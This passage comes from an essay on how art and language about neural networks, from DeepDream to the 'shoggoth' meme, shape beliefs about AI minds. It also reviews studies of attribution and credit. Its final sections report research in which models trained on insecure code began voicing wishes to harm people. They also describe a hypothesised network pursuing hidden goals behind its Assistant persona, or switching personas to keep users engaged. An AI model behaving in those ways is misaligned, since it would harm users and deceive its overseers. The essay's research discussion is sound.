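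The researchers conclude that artists who work this way can develop an intuition for how each component affects the picture. They worry that websites offering thousands of ready-made models encourage people to keep switching instead of getting to know one well. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper contains no study of artists using the plugin.

### Explanation through use

*XAIxArts Manifesto* (Bryan-Kinns, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader case for this approach. XAI stands for explainable AI. The manifesto grew out of a 2024 workshop with 39 participants, most of them researchers and artists. It argues that existing explanations are "technocentric", meaning that engineers design them to account for a model's decisions or improve productivity, and that they do little for people who want to make art. It calls for fairer access to AI tools, more openness between disciplines,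 research that values artists' own accounts of their work, and projects that use hacking and glitches to expose how a model works.

In *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency*, Zheng, Xambó Sedó and Bryan-Kinns (2026) compare learning a model to learning a material such as wood, whose grain and resistance a maker discovers by working with it. Their software lets musicians explore the latent space of a sound generator by moving a stylus over a tablet. Positions on the tablet have no simple labels like "brighter" or "louder", so musicians have to learn by ear where the sounds are.

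A good argument for this kind of explanation is that a complete diagram of the generator wouldn't tell a musician where to put the stylus, just as a diagram of a violin doesn't teach anyone to play it. The argument against it is that people can mistake familiarity for understanding, as those who watched the video about transformers discovered when they took the quiz. The evidence from Zheng and colleagues' project is mainly the reflections of four artists who were already interested in such models. Their accounts can show how artists approach a model, but not whether their beliefs about it are correct.

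Practical knowledge can be tested even when nobody can put it into words, because it should improve what people can do. Researchers could give artists two weeks with the ComfyUI plugin, then show them new prompts and ask which of four altered pictures came from bending a certain layer. A comparison group would spend the same time with a version whose layer names changed at random. If the first group did no better, its members would have learned to make interesting pictures but not what the layers do. Repeating the test with a different diffusion model would show whether the knowledge transfers.

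Researchers could give musicians a more natural task. Zheng and colleagues already asked participants in their workshops to write scores for recreating given sounds. Measuring how closely the results matched those sounds, before and after practice, would turn the exercise into a test.

Some interfaces include a step of this kind. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for finding features in a language model that match a concept the user has in mind. After choosing a feature, the user enters new sentences to see whether the feature responds, then turns it up or down to see whether the model's output changes as expected. The user can still choose easy sentences or see what they hoped to see. A stricter version would require the user to predict the result before seeing it, and an artist's tool could do the same.

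## Whether the words and pictures suggested a mind, 2015–2026

Critics of art about neural networks have long suspected that it encourages people to imagine minds inside the software. This suspicion combines three claims: the language was anthropomorphic, audiences formed false beliefs, and the art caused those beliefs. Comparing the words with the code is enough to test the first claim, but the second requires surveys of audiences, and the third requires an experiment with a comparison group.

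### What the words stand for

The 2015 post that introduced DeepDream uses many mental verbs. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe what a network "thought dumbbells looked like" and compare its output to the shapes children find in clouds. In the best-known line, they tell the network, "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!"

That sentence attributes the wanting to the researchers and the seeing to the network. The network doesn't store the goal of amplifying the activations. If someone reversed the direction of each step, the program would use the same weights to weaken the birds in the clouds instead.

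| Phrase in the post | What the program does |
|---|---|
| "Whatever you see there" | computes one layer's activations for the current picture |
| "I want more of it!" | changes the pixels to increase the sum of the squared activations |
| "thought dumbbells looked like" | changes an image until the score for "dumbbell" is high |
| "let the network make that decision" | amplifies every activation in a layer that a person has picked |
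| "dreams" | does the same, starting from random noise |

Some of these words mislead more than others. "See" is fair shorthand if it means only that the activations change when a birdlike shape appears, much as people say that an automatic door sees them coming. "Dream" implies an inner experience, and nothing in the procedure corresponds to one. The post uses the word once, in quotation marks, in a caption for pictures made from noise, but Google soon made it part of the technique's name.

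Tom White has described his subject as the "algorithmic gaze". In Perception Engines, this gaze consists of the scores that several classifiers give a drawing. The phrase is easier to defend than "dream" because art critics also use "gaze" for the assumptions behind a way of looking, as in "the male gaze". Choosing ImageNet's categories involved such assumptions.

Journalists applied "hallucination" to DeepDream, some artists use it for the output of image generators, and researchers use it for false statements that a language model presents as fact. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites the linguist Emily Bender's objection that the term may suggest that a model perceives and experiences things. The term also suggests that a special process has gone wrong, although a language model computes the probabilities of the next token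 in the same way whether the finished sentence is true or false. People call a false sentence a hallucination after comparing it with the facts.

### Machine hallucinations in the museum

Refik Anadol, an artist based in Los Angeles, took this vocabulary into major museums. In 2022, the Museum of Modern Art in New York began showing *Unsupervised*, part of Anadol's *Machine Hallucinations* series, which Anadol's studio made with a GAN trained on images of works in the museum's collection. "Hallucination" here means the ordinary operation of a generator. A person who hallucinates misperceives their surroundings, but the generator receives only a list of numbers and has no surroundings to misperceive. It would use the same calculation to produce a near-copy of a painting in the collection and its strangest abstraction.

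On 20 June 2026, Anadol and Efsun Erkılıç opened Dataland, a museum of AI art in Los Angeles. According to Killscreen's *Refik Anadol's AI museum takes your pulse as an input* (2026), each visitor wears a wristband and a scented collar and leaves with a paper token representing the data from their visit. The first exhibition, *Machine Dreams: Rainforest*, runs until 31 January 2027 (The Week, *Art Review*, 2026). The museum's publicity and press coverage have continued to use the language of minds, as in Veltman's headline *'Machines are collaborators' at this new museum of AI art* (2026).

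At least two publications compared the museum to something more mundane. Killscreen likened it to a video game, and the token, which visitors can keep or destroy, to a saved game. *My Queasy, Forest-Scented Stroll Through LA's New AI Art Museum* (Stromberg, 2026) found that it had more in common with Disneyland. Talk of dreaming machines evidently doesn't persuade everyone, but critics are a poor guide to what other visitors believe.

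### The sale of *Edmond de Belamy*

The most famous case of such language helped to sell *Edmond de Belamy*, a GAN portrait by the Paris collective Obvious. Christie's advertised it as "not the product of a human mind", and Obvious used the motto "creativity isn't only for humans". Christie's had estimated its value at $10,000, but it sold for $432,500 on 25 October 2018.

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists the people these statements left out. The members of Obvious selected, printed and marketed the image, and received all the money. Ian Goodfellow had invented GANs, and three other researchers had developed the version that produced the portrait. The artist Robbie Barrat, then 19, had written and published code for generating Renaissance-style pictures, which Obvious apparently reused with few changes. The training images were paintings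 by earlier artists.

A Christie's spokesperson also said that an algorithm had "entirely" realized the work. That was false even if the algorithm had a mind, because people had chosen the training pictures, written the code and picked this portrait from the results.

### Describing the AI as a tool or an artist

Epstein and colleagues then tested whether such descriptions change who gets credit. In their first study, participants read a story modelled on the sale, in which the picture either sold at a prestigious auction house or broke copyright law and led to a fine. They answered four questions about how humanlike the AI seemed and rated how responsible the AI and several people were for the outcome.

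Participants who rated the AI's humanlikeness above the median gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 for the rest. This is only a correlation, and holding the AI responsible may have led people to rate it as more humanlike.

To test cause and effect, the second study randomly assigned people to read about either an AI that a human artist used as a tool or an AI artist that acted for itself. Participants rated responsibility and divided a $400,000 award or fine among the people involved. The reported statistics imply about 320 participants. In the table, t is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. Dividing t by √80 converts it to standard deviations, assuming two equal groups of 160.

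| Measure | With the AI described as an artist | t | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| How humanlike the AI seemed | higher | 2.75 | 0.31 |
| Responsibility of the AI | higher | 2.59 | 0.29 |
| Responsibility of the human artist | lower | 3.38 | 0.38 |
| Responsibility of the technologist | higher | 3.16 | 0.35 |
| Money assigned to the artist | lower | 5.37 | 0.60 |
| Money assigned to the technologist | higher | 4.38 | 0.49 |

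The technologist had created the learning algorithm, so describing the AI as an artist moved some credit from the person who used the software to the person who built it. In both groups, the human artist still received the most credit, followed by the curator, the technologist and the people who had made the training pictures. The paper's p-value of 0.0004 for the AI's responsibility looks like a misprint, because a t of 2.59 corresponds to about 0.005 in a one-sided test, which is still significant.

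The two stories differed in events as well as vocabulary, because the AI artist took actions that the tool did not. A reader who believed the story about the AI artist could therefore sensibly give the human artist less credit. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the AI's behaviour from that of the anthropomorphic words. The study also didn't compare people who had seen an artwork with people who hadn't. It is good evidence that a description of how a picture was made affects who gets credit, but much weaker evidence that AI art makes people believe in machine minds.

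### Changing only the wording

Hou and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of vocabulary. They edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions each, with the same content. One version said that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants in the United States each read seven or eight pages and answered questions about AI before and after.

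The researchers compared 13 measures between the two kinds of wording using Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if the wording had an effect with how likely they are if it had none. With both technologies combined, the results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The experiment could detect a change in views. When another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect on their answers about AI's overall impact on society was about 147,000.

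But none of the 13 measures was about minds. The questions covered blame, human control, jobs, safety testing and the effect of AI on society. The closest measure was a separate task in which participants wrote about a conversation with a chatbot and the researchers counted anthropomorphic phrases. For the articles on language models, the data were about 18 times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. Hou and colleagues also tested the effect of only one reading session, and a decade of headlines about dreaming machines might have a larger effect.

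Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch no video or a short video that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much such models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

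| Type of capacity | After the companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each, although the emotional ratings remained low. The effect persisted when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers had inferred more than it told them. The effect appeared again nine months later in a study of 604 people. The videos presenting models as machines or tools didn't measurably change beliefs about mental capacities.

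The difference between the two experiments could be explained by content mattering more than vocabulary. The message of Chen and colleagues' companion video was that language models can be social partners with intentions, while Hou and colleagues kept the message the same and changed the verbs. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also measured different things. A message also had an effect in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), where videos raised people's average rating of whether robots could have a conscious mind from 3.02 to 6.36.

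### The missing experiment

*AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of the Americans surveyed saw some possibility that language models are conscious. Scientists disagree about what consciousness requires, so this belief isn't clearly false. It would be easier to disprove the belief that DeepDream recorded what a computer experienced while idle.

People's own metaphors for AI also vary. Those collected for *From tools to thieves* (2025) include a wise old friend, a shoddy thief and a copy machine, and most present AI as warm and competent. Neither survey shows that art shaped these views. Chatbots that write "I" and apologize for their mistakes are a more obvious influence, and far more people use them than visit exhibitions of AI art.

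None of these studies isolates the effect of artworks on beliefs about AI minds. In the Hallucination Machine experiments, the Sussex researchers showed people DeepDream videos but asked them about their own experience, not about what they thought the network had experienced.

Some research gives reason to doubt that a label such as "made by AI" automatically makes people see a mind at work. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* (Dolese, 2026) reviews studies in which people rated identical works as less creative, intentional and authentic when told that a machine had made them. Dolese's explanation, which is still a hypothesis, is that viewers look for the human effort and purpose behind a work and value it less when they can't find them.

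A fairly simple experiment could test the effects of the words and the pictures separately. Researchers could show one group a generated rainforest titled "Machine Dreams", a second group the same rainforest titled "computer animation", and a third group an ordinary nature film, then ask everyone whether image-generating software has experiences. Comparing the first two groups' answers would show the effect of the title, and comparing the second group's with the third's would show whether the generated pictures had an effect of their own.

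### Apophenia and corporate animism

Hito Steyerl's objection to DeepDream holds even if viewers don't believe the computer is dreaming. *A Sea of Data* (Steyerl, 2016) begins with a scrambled frame of intercepted video that looks like noise, taken from the files Edward Snowden leaked. The essay is about how governments and companies extract patterns from masses of data, and what happens to people who fit the wrong pattern. One example is SKYNET, an American programme that searched phone records in Pakistan for suspected terrorists and, by one estimate, may have misclassified about 99,000 people.

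Steyerl uses the term apophenia, the perception of patterns in random data, for this kind of error. DeepDream is the visual example, since a network trained on animals "recognizes" them in noise. Steyerl considers the results "far from mere hallucinations" because they reveal the preferences built into computer vision. The 2018 version of *A Sea of Data* argues more plainly that engineers must first teach a network what to recognize, and that it then finds what they taught it.

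Steyerl uses "corporate animism" to describe a world in which companies' products seem to come alive, much as traditional animism attributes spirits to objects such as trees and rivers. The essay's example is a picture of a plate of spaghetti and meatballs that DeepDream has covered in eyes. The essay treats this image as the face of companies that watch their users through the pictures those users share.

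Steyerl is right that the imagery reflects choices made in training, since a network trained on places produced pagodas. The comparison with apophenia is less exact, because someone who sees a face in a cloud doesn't change the cloud, while DeepDream changes the pixels until other people can see the dog too. One of the essay's notes gives a better example, citing experiments in which networks mislabeled abstract shapes as penguins, guitars and baseballs without changing the pictures.

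The eyes on the meatballs are a metaphor for surveillance, not evidence of it, because a network trained on animal photographs would produce eyes no matter who owned it. Steyerl also gives the software a kind of inner life, though with obvious irony, when she refers to the "unconscious" of networks and to lunches that watch. After a talk by Steyerl at transmediale, a Berlin festival of digital art, the writer Vera Tollmann discussed whether machines had now adopted the human tendency towards apophenia. Even a critical account of DeepDream can thus lead people to discuss it in terms of human psychology.

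### An art historian's reading

In *Dream Formulations and Deep Neural Networks*, the art historian Emily Spratt (2018) calls "deep dream" a misleading metaphor and points out that nothing in the algorithm replicates biological processes in the brain. Spratt blames the popular press for explaining the pictures as computer hallucinations, which drew attention away from their purpose of showing what a classifier had learned. Google's researchers also contributed to this interpretation by choosing the name.

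Spratt still finds it useful to compare classifiers with people. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members of a category more typical than others, so a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin. Spratt suggests that classifiers similarly label a golden retriever as a dog more easily than a Bedlington terrier, which looks like a lamb. The art historian Erwin Panofsky distinguished recognizing objects in a picture from understanding what they mean in their culture. Spratt places classifiers at the first of these levels, where they might recognize a man lifting his hat but not that the gesture is a polite greeting.

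To see how a network would handle art, Spratt ran works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art through Grad-CAM, a program that labels or captions an image and highlights the areas that most influenced the result.

| Work | Result |
|---|---|
| El Greco's *Christ Healing the Blind* | carousel |
| Thirteenth-century icon of the Madonna and Child | book jacket |
| Ancient parchment with Greek text | honeycomb |
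| Stieglitz's photograph of Georgia O'Keeffe holding her collar | "a man is holding a cell phone in his hand" |

Spratt attributes these errors to training on contemporary photographs and compares the telephone error to one that a child who had never known a world without telephones might make. This is plausible, but four selected works can't show that people and networks classify pictures in the same way. Researchers could test the comparison with Rosch's work by measuring how quickly people recognize birds in many photographs and how high a classifier scores the same photographs. If both had trouble with the same birds, the analogy would have some support. Spratt also presents Google's guess about the dumbbells as an established fact.

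### Can strange pictures correct the impression?

Results like the carousel suggest a defence of this art, because pictures that make people notice how differently a network responds to the world may discourage the idea that it sees as people do. Someone who doesn't know the story in El Greco's painting would still be unlikely to mistake it for a carousel. The abstract "penguins" are even more striking, as is the print by White that a content filter scored as adult although people saw nothing improper in it.

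Without constraints, activation maximization produces noise, which is better evidence of the difference between neural networks and human vision than DeepDream's strange pictures of dogs in clouds. Researchers and artists suppress this noise, so the images that became famous are the ones that look most like something a person might imagine.

Strangeness can also suggest a different kind of mind rather than no mind, as it did in the best-known drawing of a language model.

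### The shoggoth

Shoggoths, in H. P. Lovecraft's 1936 novella *At the Mountains of Madness*, are huge, shapeless monsters that their makers bred as servants and that later rebelled. Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* dates the first drawing of a language model as a shoggoth to 30 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Twitter user @TetraspaceWest drew two shoggoths. One was labelled "GPT-3" and the other "GPT-3 + RLHF", according to a description from *The New York Times* reproduced in ADS-L's *Meme in AI*. The second had a smiley-face mask on one tentacle.

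Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* traces how the drawing developed. By February 2023, the user @anthrupad had turned it into a diagram of training. The monster stood for what a model learns from a vast amount of text, a small human face for training on example answers, and the smiley for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. People were still handing out shoggoth stickers at an AI conference party in December 2025.

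The drawing is right that the friendly assistant is only part of what the network can produce. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to write as many different characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, consider it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network itself, but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel.

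Proponents of the persona account draw part of their evidence from models that other researchers trained to write insecure computer code. The models' answers in unrelated conversations also began to express a wish to harm people. On this account, a careless or malicious character would write insecure code, so training on it made that kind of character more likely. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the same answers no longer implied malice, and the change in unrelated conversations did not appear.

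The mask is the least accurate part of the shoggoth drawing, because it looks like a small object separate from the creature. Inside the models, the Assistant is built from the same features as other characters. Turning up a feature that is active when people in the training text are being sarcastic makes the Assistant sarcastic, just as turning up another feature produced Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* reports a direction in the activations of several open models that tracks how Assistant-like their behaviour is. This direction is closely associated with helpful, professional kinds of people. So the mask and much of the monster both draw on what the network learned about people from human writing. *Clement Dumas's Shortform* discusses a redrawing in which the mask also influences the shoggoth.

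It is less clear whether anything behind the mask has aims of its own. One commentator quoted by Lambert asked whether a model might be masks all the way down. The writer Gwern replied that masks don't compute, so something beneath them must do the computing. That is true, but a system can compute a character's words without sharing the character's goals or having any of its own, as a games console does when it runs a game with a scheming villain.

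Marks and colleagues call this the operating system view and contrast it with the shoggoth view, in which the network pursues its own hidden ends through the Assistant. They also describe a possibility in between. If a company trained a model to keep users talking, the network might learn to switch to whichever character a user finds most engaging. It would then act as if it had a goal that none of its characters has, although the mechanism might be only a simple selection rule.

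They don't claim to know which view is right. Their main reason to doubt the shoggoth view is that training can produce a good assistant by reusing characters the network has already learned, which is easier than building a new agent. But other networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so training can create goal-directed behaviour with no human character to copy. If a language model learns more in that way, its human characters may explain less of what it does.
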